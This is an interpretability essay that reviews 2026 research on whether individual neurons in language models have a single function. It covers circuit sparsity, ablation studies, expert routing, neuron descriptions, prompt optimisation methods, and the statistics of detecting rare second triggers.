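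The change in criterion is probably the most important difference. The looser criterion, "one main job with related offshoots", includes faceted neurons and allows some activations that don't match the main job. The strict definition of a monosemantic neuron allows neither. As Tigges and colleagues emphasize, the line between one concept and several related ones is also partly a matter of choice. But I doubt that the criterion explains all of the difference in results. A neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean would fail the looser test too, unless someone finds a connection that the rater missed. If such neurons are common in the one-layer model and rare in Qwen3-32B, then the networks themselves differ.

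### One neuron under several criteria

The Titanic neuron can show how the same activations lead to different verdicts. Suppose it fires 1,000 times in a large body of text, with a maximum activation of 10 (both numbers are invented).

| Activation | Times it fires | The Titanic | Other ships and voyages | Other text where "boat" comes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
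| 4 to 8 | 80 | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| below 4 | 900 | 90 | 540 | 270 |

A rater who saw only the 20 strongest activations would find that "the Titanic" explains 95% of them, so the neuron would easily pass the 2022 test. It might also get a high correlation score, since weak activations affect that score little. But a rater who saw the whole range would find that the explanation fits only 60% of the middle group and 10% of the weakest, and would give both groups low ratings.

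An audit like the one of Qwen3-32B would probably count the neuron as having one main job, with other ships as an offshoot. If the auditor treated predicting "boat" as a separate job, the neuron would move to the group with two related jobs. Under the strict definition, a Titanic neuron fires only for the Titanic, but this neuron fires for the Titanic in 157 cases out of 1,000.

Changing the label to "ships and sea travel" would cover nearly all 1,000 activations, so the neuron would no longer seem to have a second function. But if the text contained 50,000 tokens about ships and sea travel, the neuron would fail to activate on at least 98% of them. It would therefore be a very poor detector of that topic, though it detects the Titanic well.

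## Switching neurons off and tracing circuits in language models

Whether the Titanic neuron's weak activations should count against it depends partly on whether the model uses them. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the output, because a list of texts that make the neuron fire doesn't include that effect. When researchers switched off the French neuron in Pythia, for example, the loss rose mainly on French text. In 2026, several teams applied this approach to whole circuits and whole models. Some of their results bear on Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Others concern properties that are easy to confuse with having one main job.

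### How many neurons a grammatical choice needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons a language model needs for one narrow behavior, making a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should rate "are" as more likely than "is". Harder examples put a second noun before the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Each of the four versions of the task had 300 pairs of sentences for finding the neurons and 40 for testing them. In each pair, one sentence had a singular subject and the other a plural one.

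The team measured the preference of Llama 3.1 8B by the logit difference, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one. They then looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons that accounts for this difference. To test a candidate, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation over a dataset (mean ablation), so that those neurons carried no information about the particular sentence. The attention layers are not part of the circuit but keep working, bringing information about the subject to the position before the verb.

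Two scores summarize the test. Let m be the average logit difference in the intact model and m₀ the difference when all the neurons are at their averages. Let m_C be the difference when only the circuit works normally, and m_R the difference when only the rest of the neurons do. Then

faithfulness = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

completeness = (m_R − m₀) / (m − m₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 4, m₀ is 0, m_C is 3.8 and m_R is 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Completeness matters because a circuit could be sufficient for the behavior while other neurons produce the same behavior in parallel, which would keep m_R high.

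### Finding the neurons

Nobody can test every possible set of neurons, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution and took the highest-scoring ones. One of the two methods they compared, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other and adds up the effects on the logit difference. With enough steps, the sum equals the effect of changing that one neuron. But each step requires a separate backward pass through the model (a calculation also used in training), and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

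The other method, RelP, takes one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model that is linear around the current input. For instance, the Swish function multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP treats the 0.88 as a constant, so it assigns the input a credit of 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which equals the output. The ordinary gradient at this point is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input would give 2.18, overstating the contribution by about 24%. Gated neurons multiply two factors, and each would otherwise get credit for the whole product, so RelP halves the credit. The simplification affects only the ranking of neurons, because Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

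Using RelP, the team needed about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of those in the model, to reach nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They needed about as many units when they built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. They found further support for this in two Gemma 2 models.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features, partly because researchers had compared the features with the outputs of MLP blocks instead of with the neurons themselves. These outputs mix all the neurons together and have no privileged basis. Even with integrated gradients, circuits built from actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs.

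The result is good evidence against one reason for giving up on neurons. If the model spread the subject's grammatical number thinly over 10,000 neurons, no 200 of them could control the verb. The result is much weaker evidence that each of the 200 has a single function. All the test sentences follow a few templates, so a neuron that responded to both plural subjects and Korean text would have worked just as well as one that responded only to plurals. The three neurons that together identify "social security" in Pythia would also make an extremely sparse circuit, even though all three fire on unrelated phrases too.

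The comparison with autoencoders has the same limit. It shows that neurons are about as sparse as autoencoder features for this task, but autoencoder features could still respond to fewer unrelated inputs.

When the team traced connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit, though sparse, still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

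### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. They found 257 important neurons for this question in the chat version of Llama, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automated descriptions, and sorted those into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories in a different model by using learned features.

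The team then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, all except the "state" group, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

One neuron's description is roughly "the word 'is' when the text refers to state capitals". Changing only this neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the 50 questions. Few experiments on language models connect a single neuron so clearly to a step of reasoning.

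The other neurons show that a neuron can have a clear role in one circuit without having a single function. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A "capital" neuron responds to Washington, D.C., and a "say Austin" neuron to words that end in "un". Each helps the model answer this question, but a label based on that role would be a poor guide to how the neuron behaves on other text. These 23 neurons are also the ones whose descriptions looked most meaningful out of 257.

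### Keeping only the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues tested how much neuron activity a model needs for everything it does. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total at each layer. The team kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a hypothetical loss of 2.0, that increase would lower the probability it gives to the correct next token by about 6% on average.

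This means that most activity on any one token is dispensable. The team removed all the weak activations at once, so none could make up for the loss of another. The result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because neurons are ranked separately for each token, and one that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or, on the negative side, below the 3rd. They also report that they can describe stronger activations more precisely. This is a reason to give less weight to the weak activations of a neuron like the Titanic one.

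Activation strength is an imperfect guide to importance, though. The team restored reasoning with double-negative activations, in which both the gate and the input are negative. These are usually small, so a ranking by strength would tend to discard them. Averaging the loss can also obscure a rare function, as with the French neuron.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

The 2.9% figure comes from a single model, so inneratom-ai reversed the experiment. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token. The comparison covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons on every token.

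In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
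| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the way the test is set up. The test allows a model's loss to rise by 2.9%, which is a smaller amount for larger models because they usually have lower losses. A model with a loss of 3.0 is allowed a rise of 0.087, while one with a loss of 2.0 is allowed only 0.058. This makes the test somewhat stricter for larger models, but it's hard to see how that could explain a 20-fold increase.

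These numbers don't conflict with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because they cover everything a model does to predict a token, not just its choice between two verb forms. They are discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a model's computation neuron by neuron, but they are not evidence for or against monosemanticity. A larger model may use more neurons because it recognizes more about each token, and it could have one neuron for each thing it recognizes.

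The share also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert intact, an MLP block that processes every token regardless of routing. By inneratom-ai's count, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons once the shared expert is included. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same loss limit. Even the 18% figure is below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3, and the 12% figure is well below it, which suggests that results from a mixture-of-experts model may not carry over to dense ones.

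### Does the router do some of the sorting?

In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron processes only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If the router sent nearly all numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert would fire most strongly on numbers, and each might seem specialized for numbers even if its own weights were not very selective.

To test for this, inneratom-ai measured selectivity by how few distinct tokens account for a neuron's strongest activations. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the team then grouped the same tokens using k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity comes from how the tokens are grouped. The team hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,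 where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may differ there.

Even if the router causes most of the selectivity, the neurons could still be monosemantic in practice. A neuron in an expert that the router didn't choose adds nothing to the residual stream, so it doesn't matter what would have activated it. But if the selectivity comes from the router, we shouldn't expect it in models without one, and training may not have made the neurons themselves any more selective.

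### Modes and descriptions

We can learn little from a neuron's sparse activity about what its strong activations have in common. To investigate this, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive a neuron when it fires and which later ones use its output. They then grouped these small circuits by similarity and called each group a mode. Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. The others had only a few important modes.

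A finding like this needs to be compared with results for random directions, because annotators in the BERT study found patterns in random directions as often as in the neurons they examined. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines. This comparison can show whether neurons are unusual in having few modes, but not whether a particular neuron has only one mode.

Tigges and colleagues give the example of a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. Measured by causal effect, this neuron is close to having a single mode, because the rare mode contributes little to the total. Under the strict definition, a second trigger counts however rare it is. It's also unclear whether the two triggers are unrelated, since Colorado has tornadoes and both "Colorado" and "tornado" end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

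They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is much better than the 2023 descriptions suggested was possible, but a description could still miss a second function. If half of the test passages activate the neuron, the judge can miss one in ten of those and still reach 95%, as long as it makes no mistakes on the random passages, so the description could omit a trigger responsible for a tenth of the neuron's firings.

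Random text is also an easy comparison because it rarely contains near misses, such as passages about Utah when the description is "Colorado". That description could therefore get a high score even if the neuron responds to the western United States in general.

Another test measured how well a description can stand in for a neuron. Switching a neuron off increases the model's prediction loss. The team used descriptions to simulate the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly, and this reversed 73% of the recoverable increase. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and 0.08 of that was recoverable, the simulation would recover about 0.058. This is a better measure than correlation with the activations because it weights mistakes by their effect on the model. The remaining 27% could come from other functions of the neuron, or from a correct description that is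 too vague to predict the strength of each activation.

Finally, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These texts are nearly the equivalent of the optimized images used in vision research. They support the causal claim that the described property activates the neuron, but like those images, they show only what activates it most strongly.

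testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that everything depends on which texts Tigges and colleagues used. The reply proposes testing neurons on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on strings known to provoke odd behavior, on system prompts and on attempts to get around safety training. For questions about purity this is a fair demand, because a neuron with a single mode on ordinary text might have another on text that the corpus barely contains. The reply also suggests a simple benchmark, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt.

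### What triggers a neuron and what it writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because its output vector is fixed and the text affects only how much of that vector the neuron adds to the residual stream.

To read such a vector, they used a method called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the idea. Researchers nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ, record how the final layer moves in response, and average over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix J that describes the layer's typical influence on the output. For a neuron with output weights v,

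token scores = T J v

where T is the matrix that the model uses to convert its final residual stream into a score for each token. If "John" gets by far the highest score, the neuron's usual effect is to make "John" more likely.

Shone and Dunlap found that in Llama and other models, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron that adds only one concept can still respond to unrelated topics. Their "John" neuron does one thing judged by its output, but at least two topics activate it, a password tool and a Gospel.

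A count of cases where a neuron contributes two concepts at once would also miss polysemantic neurons whose triggers rarely occur together. A standard example of polysemanticity is the neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A token of Korean text is hardly ever also part of an HTTP request.

A neuron could even write two concepts every time it activates but appear to write only one. For example, its vector might be the sum of a direction for Python code and a direction for romance novels. When the text is a program, later layers might use only the Python part, so an experiment that measured the neuron's effect on the output in that context would find a single concept. The J-lens averages over many contexts, so it has a better chance of revealing both concepts if both correspond to recognizable tokens.

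Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also at Anthropic, describe neurons differently. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they write that each neuron activation contributes to several features of the computation, and that its contribution depends on the context. They assume this from the start and use it as a reason to break neurons down into learned features, so it is weaker evidence than a count of cases. Their model also has only one layer.

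The two descriptions may conflict less than they seem, because "feature" and "concept" are not the same unit. A vector that promotes "John" might also slightly promote male first names and biblical figures. A sparse autoencoder could list these as three features, while a person looking at the top tokens would see one concept. The 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore both depend on how finely concepts are divided.

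Two further results from Shone and Dunlap support the use of neurons, though they provide little evidence about what triggers them. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Similarly, the readable neurons for "alive", "woman" and "soccer" each supply part of one description of a person.

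Their practical tests allow a rough comparison between triggers and outputs. At detecting harmful text, which depends on what makes a neuron fire, neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They did about as well as trained methods at steering a model, which depends on their output vectors. These results fit the idea that neurons' outputs are cleaner than their triggers, but they are only weak evidence for it. Neurons were compared with different methods in each task, and a neuron could also detect harmful text poorly because its concept differs slightly from the label.

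### Three different properties

The 2026 studies measure whether a model uses few neurons at a time, whether a neuron has a single output, and whether it has a single trigger. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A sparsely used neuron matters on few tokens, but those tokens can come from many kinds of text. In the experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the average neuron kept its activation on 7.8% of the tokens that its expert processed. That is 78,000 tokens in a million, enough for one common concept or for 100 rare ones with 780 tokens each. Many neurons were polysemantic even in Bricken and colleagues' networks with only one active neuron at a time. Conversely, a neuron that fires on every token of French would be active throughout a French novel and could still be monosemantic.

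The "John" neuron has one output and several triggers. The neurons for punctuation at the end of a sentence are closer to having one trigger and several outputs, since they promote capitalized words but also a few lowercase names found in web addresses. If only that punctuation activates them, they are monosemantic by the usual definition, even though they promote two rather different kinds of words.

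That definition requires only a single trigger. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* likewise defines polysemanticity by what makes a neuron fire, and treats superposition as one of several possible explanations for it.

This also limits what we can conclude from the arguments against superposition. Linsefors gives several reasons to doubt that superposition occurs in MLP neurons, including that superposition throughout a model would cause too much interference. She also notes that VPD, a method that breaks a model's parameters into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If that finding is right, the model has enough neurons to give each component its own, but this doesn't show that it does.

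The modes that Tigges and colleagues identified come closest to measuring single triggers, because they reflect both what drives a neuron and how later layers use it. But a mode is not the same as a trigger. In the "John" neuron, different earlier components presumably recognize the password tool and the Gospel, while the output is identical, so the number of modes would depend on how the grouping weighs causes against effects.

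A neuron's output can suggest what triggers it. The "John" neuron may fire whenever the next word is probably "John", which would cover both known cases with one feature. Researchers could test this with new prompts where the answer is "John", such as one that ends with "Elton" or one that asks for Lennon's first name, and with prompts about Gospels and passwords where the answer is "Luke" or "Hashcat". If the neuron fired for the first group but did not fire for the second, that would be evidence that it responds to "John" being the likely next word rather than to the two topics.

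## What a rigorous demonstration requires, and why it is harder for text

A few new prompts could disprove the claim that the "John" neuron fires whenever "John" is the likely next word. But if the neuron fired on all of them, that wouldn't show that nothing else triggers it. The case for the curve neurons combined optimized images, drawn curves, photographs sampled from the whole range of activation, and the neurons' weights. Sampling the whole range works the same way for text. The other methods are harder to apply to text, and with every method it is hard to say what counts as an exception.

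### Writing text to activate a neuron

Feature visualization repeatedly makes small changes to an image's pixels to increase a neuron's activation. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted this way, and early attempts to work around this in BERT mostly failed. Newer methods replace whole tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which came from research on prompts that defeat safety training, starts with a random prompt. It uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the activation, tests a sample of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting prompt can be gibberish, so *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extended GCG to produce prompts ranging from natural text with moderate activation to garbled text with strong activation, and showed that this works for neurons.

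These searches often get stuck. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, optimized prompts for sparse autoencoder features and found that success with GCG depended strongly on the starting prompt. Prompts optimized in parallel often reached very different activations. Their method, which did better than GCG, keeps several groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. Separate groups also help test purity, because they may find different triggers.

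*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text whose activations point in a given direction in another model's residual stream. With eight attempts per feature, the trained model activated 89% of 512 autoencoder features, and for 31% it exceeded the strongest activation in a corpus of 10 million tokens. A neuron's input weights are also a direction in the residual stream, so the method should extend to ungated neurons. Gated neurons have two such directions, and text that matches one may not match the other.

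The method's failures matter more for purity. It failed to activate 6.5% of the features even after 64 attempts, and these failures were concentrated among rare features. The texts it produced were also too similar to one another. A description based on them matched only 38% of the other passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% for a description based on corpus text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a training goal that rewards only the best match, which is also why optimized images can miss a weaker second trigger.

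In another experiment, they added small components to the model, each with one input direction and one output direction, and trained each to fire on a chosen trigger, so the right answer was known in advance. When the trigger was a theme such as Norway, 69% of the generated texts named it, with whichever sign of the direction worked better. None of the texts named the trigger when it was a three-digit code, even though the components trained on codes fired on 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and on 0.1% of other codes. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a trigger that this kind of search fails to find.

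### Changing a text in small steps

"Curve Detectors" measured how a neuron's activation rose and fell as a drawn curve was rotated. The curve could be rotated by any angle, but text can't be varied continuously. Researchers could blend the numerical representations of two tokens, but no real text produces the blend. They could also replace the words of a French sentence with English ones, one at a time, but most of the intermediate sentences would be unnatural, and the result could depend on the order of replacement.

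A more practical substitute is to write pairs of texts that differ in the property of interest and little else. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched texts that should not, then revises its hypothesis based on the errors. If several distinct hypotheses do about equally well, it labels the feature polysemantic. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar search for counterexamples, in which a language model writes non-reasoning text that might still activate a supposed reasoning feature and paraphrases of reasoning that might not.

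Such tests are much stricter than a comparison with random text, but they cover only the alternatives that a person or agent has proposed. If the first hypotheses come from the top-activating examples, a trigger missing from those examples may never be proposed.

### Reading the weights

A curve neuron's 6,400 weights all come from the layer before it. A neuron in the 21st layer of Llama-3.1-8B reads from a residual stream to which 286,720 earlier neurons have contributed at the same token. The direct connection from an earlier neuron j to neuron i is roughly

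u_i · v_j

where v_j and u_i are these neurons' output and input weights. A gated neuron has a second connection of this kind, through its gate.

Attention complicates this further, because how much information it brings from each earlier token depends on the text. A neuron's activation at the word "Dallas" might strongly affect another neuron five tokens later in one sentence and have no effect in the next. There is therefore no fixed grid of weights to inspect like the one for curves. Gradient methods like the one Arora and colleagues used can trace the connections on particular prompts, but inspecting weights had the great advantage of not depending on examples.

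*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) presents a method that breaks a neuron's gate and input weights into parts that correspond to patterns in the model's vocabulary, then combines the parts into one description for positive activations and another for negative ones. In a test on 150 random neurons from three layers of Llama, these descriptions were more comprehensive than those from existing methods. Because the method starts from weights, it could reveal triggers that corpus searches miss. It is probably less suited to triggers that don't correspond to particular words, such as a position in a list.

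The handmade curve network also has only a partial counterpart in language models. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from a description, which tests what the neuron does but not how earlier layers make it do so.

### Deciding what counts as an exception

Nobody can specify "French" as exactly as the radius and angle of a curve they draw. Three reasonable definitions of French disagree on simple cases, including the French names in English text that activate Pythia's French neuron.

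| Token | The passage is in French | The word is French | The next word is probably French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dupont" in an English news report | no | yes | no |
| "software" in a French article | yes | no | yes |
| the colon in "Translate into French:" | no | no | yes |

If a neuron fires on "Dupont" in the news report, that is an error under the first and third definitions but not under the second. Researchers can avoid adjusting the concept to fit the neuron only by choosing the definition before they look at the exceptions and testing any later revision on new text.

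The choice of definition can easily affect the result more than anything else in the analysis. If 1% of a neuron's firings are on French names in other languages, the estimated error rate is either 1% or close to zero, depending on whether the definition counts them as errors. Searching for triggers that cause one firing in 100,000 makes little sense while a thousand times as many firings are in dispute.

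Curves also have borderline cases, such as straight edges and angles, but researchers could draw these and show that the neurons' response changed gradually. For text, the best option is to start with concepts that a program can recognize, such as commas or the syntax of a programming language.

### How many firings are enough

Suppose the definition is settled and a second trigger causes a share q of a neuron's firings. The probability that a random sample of n firings contains none of them is

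(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

If q is 1 in 100,000 and n is 10,000, the chance of seeing no firing with a different trigger is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. A researcher who judged 10,000 firings would probably conclude, wrongly, that the neuron has a single trigger.

A sample of n firings with no exceptions also limits how common exceptions are likely to be. Setting e^(−qn), the probability of seeing no exceptions, to 0.05 gives qn ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence the exception rate is below about 3/n. To lower this limit to 1 in 100,000, someone has to judge 300,000 firings. If the neuron is active on 1% of tokens, that takes 30 million tokens. Processing them is easy, but at ten seconds per firing, a person would need more than 800 hours to judge the firings. A single genuine exception would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 63,000.

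Even that limit would allow the second trigger to occur about 100 times in a billion tokens, since one firing in 100,000 is one token in 10 million for this neuron.

The calculation also assumes that firings are independent. A French neuron fires on nearly every token of a French document, so 300,000 firings might come from 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the second trigger occurs only in certain documents, such as transcripts of chess games, the relevant sample size is closer to 300, and the limit is 1% of documents. Sampling one firing per document avoids the problem but requires far more text.

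A language model could judge the firings, but one that wrongly flags 1% of correct firings would produce about 3,000 false exceptions in 300,000 firings. Someone would have to check every flagged firing, and the model might also miss a real exception.

The same limit applies to image neurons. Cammarata labeled about 800 images for the curve neuron. Even if those images had been a random sample of the neuron's firings and had included no exceptions, they would have shown only that fewer than about 1 in 270 firings are exceptions. Most of the evidence that curve neurons have no rare second trigger comes from their weights, and that kind of evidence transfers least well to text.

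### Looking where exceptions are likely

With random sampling, researchers spend most of their effort judging firings that are clearly in French text. An automatic language detector could set these aside. If they make up 99% of all firings, and a researcher judges 3,000 of the rest and finds no exception, the exception rate among the rest is below 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 of all firings. The model still has to process 30 million tokens, but people judge 3,000 cases instead of 300,000. This method assumes that none of the firings in French passages are exceptions. It would miss a second trigger that occurs only in French text, although such a trigger would be hard to distinguish from French.

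Gurnee and colleagues recommended searching kinds of text where French is unlikely. This also saves effort, but it still requires a lot of text. They plotted what triggers the "prime factors" neuron using 300 million tokens, whereas the German word stem that dominates its strongest activations came from a run on 10 billion tokens.

A limit of 1 in 100,000 applies only to the mixture of text that the researcher sampled. If one in 10,000 of the 300,000 firings occurs in a system prompt, the sample contains only 30 such firings, and 30 firings without an exception limit the exception rate in system prompts to about 10%. This calculation supports testingthewaters's objection that results about neurons depend on the dataset. Each unusual kind of text that matters needs its own sample.

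Searches that write new text can turn up behavior that a corpus wouldn't. *ContextBench* (2025) notes that GCG is effective at eliciting behavior that otherwise stays dormant. But a search that finds nothing gives no limit like 3/n, because we don't know how likely it was to find a trigger that exists. Researchers could estimate this by planting second triggers in neurons and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 80% of them, and we initially gave a neuron a 50% chance of having a second trigger, a failed search lowers that chance to about 17%. For triggers like the three-digit codes, a failed search would barely lower the chance.

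### Attempts to measure monosemanticity

Perhaps no neuron is perfectly monosemantic, so some researchers have tried to measure how close a neuron comes. In *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, Huang studied the ten neurons in GPT-2 small whose activations correlated best with a list of prepositions. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by replacing part of a model's computation with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For example, if the fourth word of a text is "on", the neuron gets its activation from another text whose fourth word is a preposition. If the fourth word isn't a preposition, the activation comes from another text where it isn't one either. If the neuron tracks only prepositions, the model's output should hardly change.

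Huang first measured the change in loss, with inconsistent results. For two neurons, replacing the activations completely at random even reduced the loss. A second measure, the KL divergence, compares the model's predicted probabilities for all tokens before and after the replacement. It was consistently smaller with scrubbing than with random replacement, for all ten neurons. The score is the share of the disturbance that scrubbing avoids:

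score = 1 − D_scrubbed / D_random

If random replacement causes a divergence of 0.010 and scrubbing 0.004, the score is 60%.

The score depends on both purity and uniformity. A neuron that outputs 2 for "of", 4 for "between" and 0 for every word that isn't a preposition is pure, but scrubbing would swap the 2s and 4s and lower its score. A rare second trigger would make a neuron less pure but hardly change its score, which is averaged over all tokens. The method also needs a list of words that belong to the concept regardless of context. Such a list can be made for prepositions but not for French.

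*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) uses clustering to estimate how polysemantic a neuron is. A neuron multiplies each number in the residual stream by an input weight and adds up the products. Foote calls the list of products, before they are added, a neuron embedding. Two texts can cause the same activation through different products, and clustering the embeddings should separate them. The number of clusters and the distances between them are rough measures of polysemanticity.

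For each neuron in GPT-2 small, Foote clustered up to 100 examples with at least 75% of the maximum activation. One neuron had a second trigger almost 50 times rarer than its main one. Someone who read 20 random examples for this neuron would miss the second trigger about two times in three. With 100 examples, the chance of missing it falls to 14%, and clustering makes it practical to look at that many. The method would still miss triggers that cause only weaker activations.

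A deeper problem is that the measure depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. For example, if a neuron has input weights (1, 1) and two texts give it the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3), the products are (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are orthogonal and form two clusters. Rotating the weights and both inputs by 45 degrees leaves the neuron's activations unchanged, but both products become (0, 3), and the two clusters merge into one. Since the residual stream has no nonlinearity that favors particular coordinates, it isn't clear which result is right. Foote found that the embeddings produced tighter and better separated clusters than the residual stream alone, so they are useful for exploration, but the number of clusters can't be taken as the number of concepts.

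A high score for a neuron's description doesn't show that the neuron is monosemantic either. *DUNE* (2026), which introduces a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, even though its single description had scored 0.93. The descriptions of two other neurons with mixed triggers had scored 0.64 and 0.79.

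### Images and text, or convolutions and transformers

The usual comparison between neurons for images and neurons for text sets curve neurons in an early layer of a convolutional network against neurons in transformers. These differ in architecture and often in depth, as well as in the kind of data, so the comparison does not establish that neurons for images are cleaner than neurons for text.

In both kinds of network, how monosemantic the neurons are varies with depth. In InceptionV1, the curve neurons are in the fifth layer, and the neuron for cat faces and car fronts is much deeper. In Pythia, the neurons that fire on many unrelated phrases are in early layers, and the best candidates for monosemantic neurons are mostly in the middle. Comparing the early layers of both therefore makes language models look much less monosemantic than comparing curve neurons with neurons for French does.

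Architecture also affects how readable neurons are. Cammarata's improved design made InceptionV1's last layer far more readable with the same size and data, though better tools account for some of the change. Since image models alone can differ this much, it is risky to attribute the gap between curve neurons and language-model neurons to text itself.

Some of the gap between vision and language models probably comes from text itself. Tokens are arbitrary symbols, and early layers have to assemble them into words. Gurnee and colleagues note that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and a network that needs to recognize even a small fraction of them can't have a separate neuron for each. Curve orientations, by contrast, vary continuously, and ten neurons roughly cover the range.

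To separate these causes, researchers would need to apply the same test, at matching depths, to convolutional networks and transformers that share a nonlinearity, some trained on images and others on text. Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of vision transformers with convolutional networks covers part of this. Convolutional networks trained on text would be the most informative addition.

### A protocol for one neuron

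Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model is a good candidate for a full test. It appears to detect code in the programming language Go. Unlike French, Go has a formal grammar, so a program can check whether a file is valid Go and identify which parts are comments.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs its agents to give a hypothesis that specifies what a component computes, on which tokens, and what it contributes to later layers. For this neuron, the hypothesis could be that its activation exceeds 10% of its maximum if and only if the token belongs to Go code outside comments, and that later layers use this signal to predict Go syntax. It would apply only to tokens with at least 50 earlier tokens from the same file, because the neuron can't respond to later text. Researchers could adjust the cut-off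 and the treatment of comments on a small pilot sample, but would then have to fix both and use new text for everything after that.

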